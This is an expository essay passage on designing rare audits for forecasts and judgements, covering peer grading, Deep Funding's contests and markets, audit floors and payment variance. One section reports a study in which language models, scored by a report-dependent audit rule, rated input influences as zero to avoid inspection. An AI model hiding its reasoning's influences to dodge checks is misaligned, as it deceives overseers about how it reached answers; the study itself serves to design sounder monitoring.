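Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown studied a similar problem in peer grading, where students mark one another's essays and a teacher can check only a few. A course can give students a reason to work on the unchecked essays by rewarding them for agreeing with each other, using one of a family of rules called peer prediction. But students can also agree by all grading on something easy to see, such as the quality of the prose. They compared these rules with a simpler scheme that rewards accuracy on the checked essays and gives everyone the same credit on the rest. They proved that, for a broad class of peer-prediction rules, making honest work the students' best option takes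 at least as many checks as it does under the simpler scheme. Their result supports refunds or a fixed payment on unaudited questions, because a reward for agreement can give forecasters a reason to agree on something easy instead of doing the work.

### Predicting one researcher's judgements

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, described a similar design without a market and called it prediction-augmented evaluation. His example is Samantha, a trusted reviewer who scores research papers from 1 to 10 but cannot read them all. Other people have a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, giving a probability for each possible score. Samantha then reviews 10 of them, chosen at random. After several batches, outsiders can see how accurate the predictions are and decide how much to rely on them for papers she never reads.

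Gooen and collaborators tried this in 2019 with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an evaluator known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate favoured industrialisation more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on a first estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They received a base sum plus a payment that depended on how far they beat the group's combined forecast. Van Nostrand then researched eight claims that the organisers had picked at random from the ten.

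The combined forecasts of nineteen people, most with some interest or experience in forecasting, earned about the same average score as assigning a 70% probability to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates did about as well as assigning such an event roughly 5%. A second group, recruited through an online platform for paid tasks, did no better than those estimates, but its members were at a disadvantage because they didn't know who would judge the claims.

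Counting the value of everyone's time, the nineteen forecasters cost about 20% more per question than Van Nostrand did, and the same money spent on them yielded about 72% as much information. A smaller group might have been better value, since most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question. But the first forecaster on most questions was one of the best, so two average people might not have done as well.

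The experiment offers encouraging evidence that people can forecast a thoughtful person's conclusions, but it tells us much less about rare audits, because Van Nostrand checked 80% of the claims. The forecasters also said they chose questions mainly for interest and secondarily for potential earnings. People who enjoy a question will work on it for less money than the effort condition implies. An organiser with ten questions on economic history can rely on that interest more easily than one with a thousand questions on chatbot etiquette.

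A programme called SCORE came closer to the scale that value forecasting would need. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, wanted to know which social science findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. In one of the programme's projects, Replication Markets, forecasters gave probabilities for about 3,000 published claims, although researchers could test only a small fraction of them. Forecasters will evidently answer thousands of questions even when few of them will be checked. However, the tested claims were not a purely random sample, because researchers could only repeat studies that were practical to repeat. Replications are also easier to audit than considered values, because their results don't depend on anyone's opinion.

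### Deep Funding's contest

Deep Funding tries to put Buterin's ideas into practice. Ethereum depends on thousands of pieces of free software, and donors do not know how much each one deserves. The project, whose slogan is that AI should be the engine and humans the steering wheel, asks people to submit models that assign weights to divide the credit among the pieces of software. A jury then checks a small part of the work. Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement* gives the eventual goal as 15,000 weights, with jurors comparing a randomly selected set of contributions.

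A juror sees two projects, picks the more valuable one and states how many times more valuable it is. Each entry also implies a ratio between the two projects, and its penalty is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. If a juror says 8 times, an entry that implies 2 times is two doublings away and gets a penalty of 4, as does an entry that implies 32 times. As with the quadratic score, an entrant minimises her expected penalty by submitting the average she expects, which here is the average logarithm of the jurors' answers.

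*Deep Funding Jury Analysis* (2025) examines the first 611 comparisons, which 51 jurors made between December 2024 and March 2025. Two jurors who saw the same pair of Ethereum's main components picked the same project 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For pairs from the more varied software underneath those components, jurors agreed 89% of the time. The median juror spent 2.8 minutes on a pair of main components and 1.3 minutes on a pair from the underlying software. Deep Funding has therefore tested ways to pay people for forecasting quick individual opinions, which may be quite different from the verdict of a panel that has heard evidence for a weekend.

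An open contest followed, with a deadline of June 30, 2025. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* lists a prize pool of $30,000. The organisers set aside another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design. Late in 2025 they held a trial with 45 software projects and about 700 expert comparisons. Entrants could train and test their models on 407 of these, and the organisers ranked the 30 entries on comparisons they had held back. They then divided real money among the 45 projects using the winning model's weights.

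Audits were not rare in this trial either. Forty-five projects make 990 possible pairs, so 700 comparisons covered a large share of them, even allowing for repeats. Audits become rare only when a contest covers the thousands of smaller packages.

Entrants mostly looked for general methods, as the effort condition predicts. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, relied on the contest's data and scoring formula instead of gathering more facts about the projects, reasoning that a model with dozens of features can fit a set of noisy judgements perfectly and then fail on new ones. A later contest was about how to divide credit among the packages that each project uses. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, noticed that the jurors' app filled in weights before they started. Since most jurors would probably change only a few of these, Anas treated them as the best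 guide to the jurors' answers. For the 80 projects without public jury data, Anas used a formula to combine eight public signals.

This was a sensible way to win, but it shows how a forecaster can predict a verdict without learning anything about the question. If jurors mostly keep the suggested weights, a forecaster can predict the jury accurately by predicting the software's defaults. Better pay for accuracy would only make entrants copy the defaults more carefully. The organiser has to change how the jury works, for instance by having jurors write down their own answer before they see a suggestion.

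### Prizes for the closest match

Contests limit an organiser's spending even more firmly than plain scores do, because the prize is the same however many people enter. But a prize for the highest score is not a proper scoring rule, even if the score itself is proper. A good average score doesn't win a forecaster the prize if someone else's is higher.

Suppose the correct probability is 0.7 on all 1,000 questions, and 100 rivals report it honestly. An entrant who does the same has about a 1% chance of the prize, since everybody ties. If she instead reports 0.9 on every question, she lowers her expected score but wins if at least 17 of the 20 panels endorse, which has about an 11% chance of happening.

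She can improve her chances further by submitting a second entry under another name. An entry that reports 0.5 everywhere wins whenever 11 panels or fewer endorse, which also happens about 11% of the time. With one entry at each extreme, she wins 22% of the time, even though both are less accurate than everyone else's. More audits would make such lucky wins less common, but the contest exists because audits are rare.

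Deep Funding's original design was to find the blend of entries that best fitted the jurors' answers, and divide the reward according to each entry's share of the blend. This creates a different temptation, which is to move only part of the way from the crowd towards what one believes. Suppose every other entrant says that one project is twice as valuable as another. A newcomer thinks the jurors' average will be either 4 times or 16 times, with equal probability, so her honest entry under the squared-log score is 8 times. If the jurors say 16, her entry gets the whole reward. If they say 4, the best fit is halfway between 2 and 8 on the logarithmic scale, and she gets half. If she instead submits 4 times, she gets the whole reward in both cases. Copying is also a problem, because fitting a blend does not distinguish an original entry from a duplicate, so the copier can collect part of the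 reward.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that removes the reason to exaggerate. For each audited question, it holds a lottery for one point, and the entrant with the most points at the end wins the prize. If there are n entrants, an entrant's chance of getting the point is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others).

The chances add up to 1, and with the quadratic score none of them can be negative. Her report affects only her own score, so she maximises her chance of getting the point by maximising her expected score, and she does that by reporting honestly.

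If two entrants forecast a question whose correct probability is 0.7, and one reports 0.9, the other does better by reporting 0.7 than by exaggerating. Reporting 0.7 gives her a 46% chance of the point when the panel endorses and a 66% chance when it rejects, for an average of 52%. If she reports 1, her average chance falls to 47.5%. In an ordinary contest on the same question, reporting 1 would beat her rival 70% of the time.

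Honesty remains the best strategy over many questions if their verdicts are independent. If one scandal could turn every panel against AI companies, for example, an entrant might gain by gambling on it across all her forecasts. The other drawback is that the winner depends heavily on luck. With 100 entrants, nobody can have more than a 2% chance of a point on any question, however good her forecast, so after only 20 audits the winner would be more or less random. Entrants would still have an incentive to be honest, but the best forecaster would have little more to gain than the others, and so little reason to work hard.

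### From prizes to a market

Deep Funding's organisers chose instead to replace the contest with a market. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta give two reasons in *Deep Funding*. Prizes had given people a reason to submit several models and collect on whichever turned out to be accurate. Entrants also had to supply a weight for every project, including ones they knew nothing about. In a market, they could choose to bet only on projects they had an opinion about, and their winnings would come from other traders and the money the organisers put in to start trading.

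Their plan for unaudited questions is clever. They want to forecast, among other things, each project's "originality", the share of credit that belongs to the project itself and not to the software it builds on. Jurors judge only some projects, and traders do not know in advance which. For $1, a trader can buy a full set of tokens, one for each project. If jurors judge 20 projects, each of those 20 tokens pays five cents, and the others pay nothing. A trader can also split a token into an UP part, which pays more if the jurors score originality high, and a DOWN part, which pays more if they score it low.

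With 1,000 projects, each token costs a tenth of a cent and pays fifty times that if the jurors judge its project. This again scales the payouts, but the organiser doesn't need a budget for it because the money comes from the traders' own deposits. Traders compare the price of an UP part with the price of the whole token, so the ratio between the two predicts the score jurors would give. Yeung and colleagues compare the traders to students who have to study every topic because any could come up in the exam.

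They also argue that if traders don't know who the jurors are, they cannot exploit the jurors' personal biases and will have to bet on what each project is really worth. Anas's entry suggests this is too optimistic. Traders can predict a bias that most jurors share, such as leaving an app's default weights alone, without knowing the jurors' names.

The late-2025 trial also ran a market, which was settled using the same comparisons as the contest. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status update on the project, reports that traders staked more than $10,000 on their predictions. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with, of whom five made a profit and three made small losses. The organisers also supplied about $44,000 to keep the market liquid and got back about $38,000. They treat the $6,000 difference as the price of the information. That is fair only if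 the market's final prices were closer to the jurors' answers than its starting weights were, which the update assumes.

The subsidies bring back a milder form of the incentive to gamble that the market was meant to remove. In the next round, successful model builders could keep any profit they made with the trading credits, and had to return only what was left if they lost. Because the organiser bears the loss, a trader can gain from a bet at fair odds, and even from one at slightly bad odds.

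That round was to divide $350,000 among 98 projects and the software they depend on, with market prices setting the shares. When the update appeared, the organisers had collected about 500 judgements from 50 people, but traders had bet only $1,500. One extra percentage point of the fund would be worth $3,500 to a project and its dependencies, more than twice all the bets so far. The organisers answer that if a project pushes up its own price, anyone who bets against it profits. But this works only if other traders notice and expect enough profit, given the chance of an audit, to be worth the effort.

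## The case for choosing which forecasts to audit

A uniform draw gives every question the same chance of a panel, even when nobody doubts the answer. If 800 of the 1,000 questions are so settled that any forecaster would say 0.99 or 0.01, then on average 16 of the 20 panels will meet on settled questions. At $200,000 a panel, the organiser spends $3.2 million confirming answers that forecasters already expected. Critics would instead send the panels to important questions, questions on which forecasters disagree, markets with the most money in them, or answers that somebody has paid to challenge.

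Supporters of choosing which forecasts to audit can add that a verdict may be useful for more than settling forecasts. An organiser about to act on a forecast about the voting age might want a real deliberation first, and the same panel can also settle the forecasts.

Some systems already combine random checks with chosen ones. *Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes peer-grading software for university courses. By default, the software picks assignments uniformly at random for teaching assistants to re-grade. Instructors can target high grades instead, and assistants can look for additional assignments on which the student graders disagree. Vitalik Buterin's 2024 essay suggests running the expensive process on random markets, the most heavily traded ones, or a mixture.

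### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes a small experiment with such a mixture. Kleros runs an online court with randomly selected jurors, and its co-founder, Clément Lesaege, judged the films. He asked people to suggest films he would like or dislike, and shared his past ratings so they could study his taste. For each of 16 films, traders then predicted the percentile it would reach among all the films he had rated. A percentile of 65 means he liked it more than 65% of them.

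Lesaege would watch only five films: the three with the highest market estimates, one picked at random and one of his own choice. Traders would neither make nor lose money on the other 11.

Watching the three highest-rated films helps Lesaege spend his evenings on films he will enjoy, but it can distort the prices. Suppose the third-placed film stands at 80, the fourth stands at 75, and a trader thinks Lesaege would put the third at 60. She can bet that its price is too high, but if her selling pushes the price below 75, the film loses its guaranteed viewing and her bet will probably be refunded. Lesaege would then watch the film only if the random draw selected it, a chance of about one in 13, or if he chose it himself. She therefore has a reason to stop selling just above 75. A trader who thinks a lower-placed film is underrated has an extra reason to buy, because pushing it into the top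 three guarantees that her bet will count.

Kleros calls the experiment intentionally low-stakes and uses it to test its trading interface. The choice of films also limits what the results can show about the market's accuracy. Traders expected Lesaege to like three of the five, so the market could do well on those and still be bad at predicting which films he would hate.

### Letting doubters pay for the panel

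An organiser can leave the choice of questions to other people by letting them pay to dispute an answer. Readers who replied to Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* proposed several versions. In one, the first player deposits a token in support of yes or no, and anyone can reverse the answer by depositing twice as much as the previous player. If nobody does, the winning side splits the losing side's deposits. If the deposits pass 1,000 tokens, which takes about ten rounds of doubling, a human judge decides and takes a fee of perhaps 100 tokens.

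Another reader built a prototype in which the market's favoured answer stands unless someone challenges it before a deadline. Each challenge costs twice as much as the last, and a moderator decides after a set number of challenges. Kleros used a similar procedure to record the results of its film markets, and its jurors were available to settle disputes.

Challenges direct attention to questions on which people disagree strongly enough to risk money, and the losers pay for the judging. This works well when a moderator can judge a post in a minute, but less well when judging requires a panel. Suppose the standing answer is that a panel would endorse a policy, and a challenger thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the panel would reject it. The loser pays the winner an agreed stake and also pays $200,000 for the panel. On average, the challenger gains 0.4 times the stake and pays $60,000 towards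 the panel, so she can expect a profit only if the stake exceeds $150,000. She also needs an opponent willing to risk as much.

Hanson's audit lottery would make challenges cheaper, because a pot of $4,000 could buy a 2% chance of a $200,000 panel. But a challenge still suits a yes-or-no answer better than a probability, because the panel could reject the policy without showing that a forecast of 0.7 was wrong.

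Auditing only disputed forecasts also misses the mistakes that everyone shares. All six simulations of the South Korean nuclear panel got the verdict wrong in the same direction, so an organiser that looked for disagreement among them would have found none. Auditing only the most heavily traded markets has a similar weakness, since a false price is most likely to last in a market that nobody else is watching.

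### When a report changes its own chance of an audit

A more serious danger arises when a forecaster can influence the chance of an audit through her report. Suppose the organiser worries most about confident forecasts of endorsement, because officials will act on them. It audits each question with probability 0.02 × r, where r is the report, and still multiplies the payment by 50. A forecaster who believes the chance of endorsement is 0.7 can then expect

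r × [0.79 − (r − 0.7)²].

The part in brackets is her expected quadratic score, which is highest at r = 0.7. But because that score is multiplied by r, the whole payment keeps rising until r reaches 1, so her best report is 1.

Now suppose the organiser writes the same rule as a penalty, −(r − y)². With a fixed audit chance, the forecaster's best report would stay the same, but here the chance depends on her report, and her best report becomes 0. The reward is the penalty plus 1, and she receives that 1 only after an audit, so she wants audits under the reward and wants to avoid them under the penalty. Even an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 when a panel meets. If she reports 0, no panel meets and her penalty is 0.

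| Report | Audit chance | Reward × 50 | Penalty × 50 | Reward ÷ actual chance | Penalty ÷ actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.553 | −0.147 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.675 | −0.225 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.020 | 0.700 | −0.300 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The last four columns give her expected payment. Replacing the 1 with another constant does not solve the problem, because the right constant depends on her belief, which the organiser does not know. An honest forecaster with a belief of 0.7 neither gains nor loses from an audit if the constant is 0.21, but for a belief of 0.9 the constant would have to be 0.09.

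The solution is to divide each payment by the audit chance the organiser used. The r's then cancel, and 0.7 is again the best report among those with some chance of an audit. A report of 0 has no chance of one, so under the penalty a forecaster who reports 0 loses nothing, while an honest forecaster loses 0.21 on average.

The organiser can close this gap with an audit floor, a minimum chance of audit that applies whatever the forecaster reports. If the chance is 0.002 + 0.018 × r, where r is the report, a report of 0 is still audited one time in 500. Dividing the penalty by the chance of audit brings the expected penalty for reporting 0 to 0.70, so an honest report again has the lowest expected penalty.

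### Explanations that avoid inspection

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied the same danger in a different setting. A language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In one example, the model has to say which of two candidates is more likely to get a job. A checker can swap the candidates' race and gender, or remove the punctuality requirement, and see whether the answer changes. By default, the checker tries three changes for each part it inspects.

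Each change costs money, so one way to save is to inspect mostly the parts that the model calls important. The researchers score the model with a quadratic penalty, as in the penalty columns above. They prove that honesty is then not the model's unique best strategy if at least two parts sometimes change the answer and sometimes don't. Three tries give only a noisy estimate of such a part's influence, so even an honest rating has an expected penalty. The model can avoid inspection, and therefore any penalty, by rating everything 0. A bonus for each inspected part that the model had called important creates the opposite problem, because the model can then gain by overrating parts that had no influence.

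Their remedy is for the checker to reserve a share of its inspections for parts chosen without regard to the ratings, and to distribute the rest in proportion to the ratings. They prove that rating honestly beats rating everything 0 once the reserved share passes a threshold. In their experiments, 10% was enough in almost every case.

Panels may need a much larger share, because a single yes-or-no verdict is noisier than the average of three tries. If every question has a 0.7 chance of endorsement, the formula gives a threshold of 30% with one panel per audit and 12.5% with three independent panels.

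Their theorem compares honesty only with rating everything 0, which leaves open whether a smaller distortion could do better than both. Zhang and colleagues checked such distortions numerically and found that honesty did best whenever the floor was at least 10%, but this does not hold for every design. For example, a forecaster's audit chance might be 0.006 + 0.02 × r, where r is her reported rating, with her penalty multiplied by 50 after an audit. If she believes 0.7 and reports it, the floor supplies 30% of her audit chance. Her expected penalty is 0.21 whether she reports 0.7 or 0, but only about 0.197 if she reports 0.57, because a small understatement barely affects her accuracy and makes an audit less likely.

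The language model has less to gain from this trick because its ratings split a fixed number of inspections among parts of the same input, so fewer inspections of one part mean more for the others. In the forecaster's case, a floor on the audit chance is not enough, and the organiser also has to divide by the actual chance.

Zhang and colleagues first tested their theory on a program that calculates the best ratings under each rule. When inspections followed the ratings, the program reduced 36.9% of them to zero and left 63.1% honest. When the bonus was added, it exaggerated 63.1% of them. Since the figures match, the program seems to have been honest under the first rule mainly about parts that had no influence to hide. It was honest every time when inspections ignored the ratings, and about 98% of the time with a 10% floor. Two other proper scores gave the same pattern.

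They then tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models. Each model saw a menu of possible ratings, with the expected reward beside each, and was told to pick the rating with the highest reward. The models almost always hid the influences when inspections depended on the ratings, and were honest when inspections did not. This is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because a model only had to find the largest number in a list. When the menu left out the rewards and only described the audit rule, the models adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they hid more when inspections depended on the ratings, and the effect was clearer in the two strongest models.

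A floor is useful even if nobody is trying to cheat. In one ordinary test question, Helen did badly on the maths part of an interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths and gave gender an importance of 0, but changing the candidates' identities changed its answer. A checker that inspected only the factors the model rated as important would have missed this.

### When high claims deserve more checks

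Sometimes it is best to audit certain reports more than others. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider students who take an exam at home and report their own scores. The teacher can call some of them in to repeat it under supervision. Students want high grades, and the teacher wants to give accurate ones while checking as few students as possible.

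If a check reveals a student's true score exactly, the best rule has a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 and no fines, anyone who reports 0.5 or less gets 0.5 without a check. A student who reports a higher score r is checked with probability (r − 0.5)/r, and gets zero if the check shows the report was false. A weak student who claims 0.8 has a 37.5% chance of being checked, so she can expect 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as she would get by telling the truth.

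Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule improves on this family of cut-off rules if honesty must always be a best strategy, honest students must never lose marks, and fines are limited. If scores were distributed as they are on the SAT, an American college admission test, a teacher could check 20% of students and inflate grades by less than 5% on average.

Their result depends on two conditions that do not hold for value forecasts. First, every student wants a higher grade, so the teacher can ignore students who claim to have done badly. A forecaster who is paid for accuracy has no preference for high numbers, and if she has a stake in the policy, she may want to push the forecast in either direction. Second, the teacher can tell for certain that a student lied, whereas a panel's rejection is consistent with an honest forecast of 0.7.

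Meir and colleagues also consider noisy checks, since a good student can have a bad day. They show that the teacher cannot simply apply a proper score to the students she checks and give the rest the grades they claim, even with a fixed bonus. Students would have a reason to lie unless she checked everyone. Their simplest working rule sets the audit chance equal to the report. It pays ¼ + r if there is no audit and 2y − ¾ if there is one, where y is the result of the check. The expected payment is

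¼ + p² − (r − p)²,

which is highest when the report r equals the true belief p.

This shows that a report can affect its own chance of being audited without weakening the incentive to be honest, provided that the payments to unaudited forecasters compensate exactly. But the rule audits 70% of forecasts of 0.7. A more general version can reduce the audit chance to 0.04 × r, but it requires large payments. A forecaster who reports 0.7 then receives 17.75 if there is no audit. If there is one, she owes about 575 if the panel endorses and 625 if it rejects. Few people would agree to forecast on those terms, and the organiser might not be able to collect the money.

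### Checking the rarer answer

Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, found that audits that depend on the report can save work even when the checks are noisy. In their model, each student decides whether to put effort into reading an assignment, then reports it as good or bad. A teaching assistant grades some of the assignments, and a student whose report is checked earns a fixed reward if it matches the assistant's grade.

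In one example, 80% of assignments are good, everyone who reads one judges it correctly 90% of the time, and the reward outweighs the effort 25 to 1. If the assistant must check "good" and "bad" answers with the same probability, it has to grade half the assignments to make honest work every student's best choice. Under the optimal rule, it checks about 10% of the students who say "good" and 29% of those who say "bad". With three students per assignment, it then grades 18% of the assignments.

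The saving comes from reducing the reward for lazy guesses. A student who always says "good" without reading will match the assistant 74% of the time, but is rarely checked and so rarely rewarded. One who always says "bad" will match only 26% of the time, but is checked nearly three times as often. Both can expect the same reward, so guessing the more common answer has no advantage.

An organiser could get about two-thirds of this saving without using reports to choose which forecasts to audit. If the assistant grades a random 29% of assignments and pays only 35% of the reward when an answer of "good" matches the grade, each answer has the same expected reward as under the optimal rule. Both approaches require the organiser to know how common good assignments are and how often people misjudge them. An organiser asking a new kind of value question would not know how often panels endorse what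 they are asked about or how well forecasters can predict the panels' answers.

### Setting the chances before the forecasts arrive

The organiser can audit some questions more often than others without giving forecasters control over the audits. It sets each question's audit chance before the forecasts come in, using public information such as past verdicts, opinion polls and the importance of the decision. It then divides each audited payment by that question's audit chance, so honest forecasts still earn the highest expected payment.

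*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to set each item's chance of being checked when researchers have a model's predictions for a large set of items but can check only a few. To estimate the true average, the researchers start with the average prediction. For each item they check, they add a correction based on the model's error divided by the item's chance of being checked. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor. It is most precise when each item's chance is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on similar items.

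An organiser can use the same method to estimate its forecasters' average score. It predicts the score on each question from public information and uses the audits to correct the predictions. Suppose scores typically differ from the prediction by 0.05 on the 800 settled questions and by 0.25 on the 200 disputed ones. The best plan is to audit each settled question with probability 1.1% and each disputed one with probability 5.6%, which makes the multipliers 90 and 18. On average, panels meet on about 9 settled questions and 11 disputed ones. These 20 audits give as precise an estimate as about 36 audits chosen uniformly at random.

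If forecasts are accurate, their quadratic scores vary most near 0.15 and 0.85, not near 0.5, where the verdict is most uncertain. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.75 whatever the panel decides, so the organiser learns nothing about its score from an audit. But an organiser that wants to estimate how many of the 1,000 policies panels would endorse should concentrate on forecasts near 0.5, because that is where a verdict differs most from its forecast.

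Zrnic and Candès report that their method can cut the number of checks by over 80% compared with a classical survey. Some of that reduction comes from using predictions, which a classical survey doesn't use. The benefit of targeting also depends on knowing where the errors are. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor guesses about uncertainty can make the results very noisy. If the organiser wrongly considers a question almost certain and gives it one chance in 10,000 of being audited, a surprising verdict from that audit will count 10,000 times over.

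Zrnic and Candès deal with this by mixing the targeted chances with a uniform draw. If half of the 20 audits are uniform, every question has at least a 1% chance, and no multiplier exceeds 100. This minimum chance protects the estimate from the organiser's mistakes and the forecasts from manipulation. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) go further by learning from the data how strongly the chances should respond to uncertainty. They consider only rules that change smoothly.

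These statisticians usually measure uncertainty with the same model that makes the predictions. That is harmless when the model has nothing to gain, but a paid forecaster could claim to be certain to avoid an audit. Dividing by the actual chance of an audit prevents this from raising her average payment, but she could still steer panels away from questions where she has reason to mislead people.

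Disagreement among forecasters is harder to use, because the organiser sees it only after the reports come in. The organiser can still keep each forecaster's report from affecting her own chance of payment by calculating that chance from everyone else's forecasts, much as Meir and colleagues set each student's cut-off using only the other students' reports. It would then hold the panel with a probability at least as high as the largest of these calculated chances. To keep each forecaster's overall chance of payment at her calculated figure, it would sometimes leave a verdict out of her pay. Zarkoob and colleagues also found that the cheapest rule sometimes ignores an assistant's grade when paying a student, even though the assistant has already done the grading.

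The organiser divides each audited forecast's score by its chance of being audited, so auditing important questions more often does not give forecasters more reason to work on them. To get more work on those questions, the organiser has to offer a larger reward per point on them. It can also guarantee panels for the five questions where a mistake would do the most harm, and draw the other 15 questions to audit at random from the remaining 995. Forecasts on the five would earn their plain score, and an audited forecast on any other question would earn about 66 times its score.

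## How much noise rare audits add to rewards

Dividing a payment by a small audit chance keeps its average the same but makes it vary widely from question to question. The variance measures this variation as the average squared distance between a payment and its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the payment and gives the typical distance from the mean.

If every question had a panel, the honest forecaster who believes 0.7 would score either 0.91 or 0.51, with a mean of 0.79, a variance of about 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

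### Where the variance comes from

The variance of any random amount equals the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. The scaled payment is zS/q, where S is the score, q is the audit probability, and z is 1 if there is an audit and 0 if not. Squaring z changes nothing, so the square of the payment is zS²/q². Since z is 1 with probability q, the mean of that square is E[S²]/q, where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The variance of the scaled payment is therefore

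E[S²]/q − (E[S])².

In the running example, E[S²] is 0.7 × 0.91² + 0.3 × 0.51², or about 0.658. With q at 0.02, the variance is 0.658/0.02 − 0.624, or about 32.3, which is 960 times the variance with full auditing. The standard deviation is 5.7, about seven times the average payment.

Very little of this noise comes from how the panel votes. Suppose a forecaster scored 0.79 on every question, whatever the verdict. She would still receive 39.50 for one question in fifty and nothing for the rest, and the variance of her reward would be 30.6. About 95% of the noise in the running example therefore comes from scaling up a constant that the forecaster would have earned regardless of the verdict.

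### Paying the constant part up front

The organiser can remove most of this noise with a baseline payment. It pays a fixed amount b on every question, audited or not, and scales up only the difference between the score and b:

b + (z/q) × (S − b).

The average payment is still E[S]. As long as b does not depend on the report, honesty still earns the most on average. The variance becomes

Var(S)/q + (E[S] − b)² × (1/q − 1),

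where Var(S) is the variance with full auditing. The second term disappears when b equals the forecaster's expected score. With b at 0.79, the variance falls from 32.3 to 0.0336/0.02, or about 1.68.

The organiser does not know the forecaster's expected score in advance, but a rough guess works nearly as well. A baseline of 0.75, the score a report of 0.5 always gets, gives a variance of 1.76. The drawback is that forecasters can now lose money, as the table shows for the honest forecaster and for one who reports 1 and is wrong.

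| Baseline | Variance, honest report of 0.7 | No audit | Audited and endorsed | Audited and rejected | Report of 1, audited and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.3 | 0 | 45.50 | 25.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 5.8 | 0.50 | 21.00 | 1.00 | −24.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 8.75 | −11.25 | −36.75 |
| 0.79 | 1.68 | 0.79 | 6.79 | −13.21 | −38.71 |

With the best baseline, an honest forecaster who reports 0.7 owes about 13.2 when a panel rejects, even though that forecast implies a rejection three times in ten. Many organisers could not collect the money or would not be allowed to.

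Writing off the debt would ruin the incentive to report honestly. If the baseline is 0.79 and nobody has to pay, a forecaster who believes 0.7 gets nothing after an audited rejection whether she reports 0.7 or 1. She would therefore report 1, because that raises her payment after an audited endorsement from 6.79 to 11.29.

If forecasters can lose at most 10 on a question, the baseline cannot exceed 10/49, or about 0.20, and the variance is still 18.5. If they cannot lose anything, the baseline must be zero. The organiser could instead add a fixed fee of 38.71 to every question to cover the worst possible loss, but that would raise the average payment from 0.79 to 39.50.

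### Payment noise in Audited Pivot Scoring

Zhou and colleagues measured how much noise audits add to payments in their mechanism, which combines a scaled score with charges for being chosen. They held the agents' reports fixed and replayed the audits at seven rates between 5% and 100%, so only the random choice of what to audit could change the payments. At a 10% audit rate, the payments' variance was 15.4 times its full-audit level on web-search queries and 30.1 times that level in a second test, where agents diagnosed database faults.

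The draw picked none of the agents in about half of the cases (53.7% and 52.9% respectively). This is expected when each of six agents has a separate 10% chance of being picked, since 0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53.

A tenfold cut in audits might seem to imply a tenfold rise in variance. The formula in their appendix, which is the same as the one above, explains why the rise was larger. Dividing the scaled variance by the full-audit variance gives

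1/q + (1/q − 1) × (E[S])²/Var(S),

with S now standing for everything the mechanism pays only after an audit. The ratio is exactly 1/q only if those payments average zero. If the audited part accounted for all the variation in their agents' payments, a ratio of 15.4 would mean that the squared mean was 0.6 times the variance, and a ratio of 30.1 that it was 2.2 times the variance.

Honest scores in the running example are high and close together, so their squared mean is 18.6 times their variance. The same 10% audit rate would multiply the variance by 177. Because a ratio from one mechanism is a poor guide to another, an organiser should calculate its own from the scores it expects.

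Raising the stakes does not help a forecaster's skill stand out from this noise. Zhou and colleagues tried giving the score eight times as much weight in the simpler rule that has no pivot charge. The rule needed roughly that much weight to match the full mechanism when agents miscalculated their payoffs. The change makes honesty worth eight times as much on average, but it also multiplies the standard deviation of the score's contribution by eight, and its variance by 64.

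### Pooling a thousand questions

A forecaster who answers many questions cares more about her total pay than about any single payment. Suppose she answers all 1,000 questions, believing and reporting a probability of 0.7 on each, and the verdicts are independent. Her expected total is 790 under every design below.

| Design | Standard deviation of the total | As a share of 790 |
|---|---|---|
| A panel for every question | 5.8 | 0.7% |
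| A separate 2% draw for each question, no baseline | 180 | 23% |
| A separate 2% draw for each question, baseline of 0.79 | 41 | 5% |
| Exactly 20 questions drawn, no baseline | 41 | 5% |

When each question is drawn separately for audit, the number of audits varies, so equally good work would earn about 590 with 15 audits and about 990 with 25. Drawing exactly 20 questions removes this source of luck as effectively as the best baseline does.

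A baseline makes no difference to her total when the sample size is fixed. It adds b on each of 1,000 questions and subtracts 50b on each of 20, and these cancel. Her total is 50 times the sum of her 20 audited scores, which cannot be negative. An organiser can therefore avoid debts by settling accounts once, after the last panel, with forecasters who answered every question.

This does not work for someone who answers only 50 of the questions. She can expect one audit on average, and has about a 35% chance of none. For her, a baseline still removes a lot of noise but can still leave her in debt.

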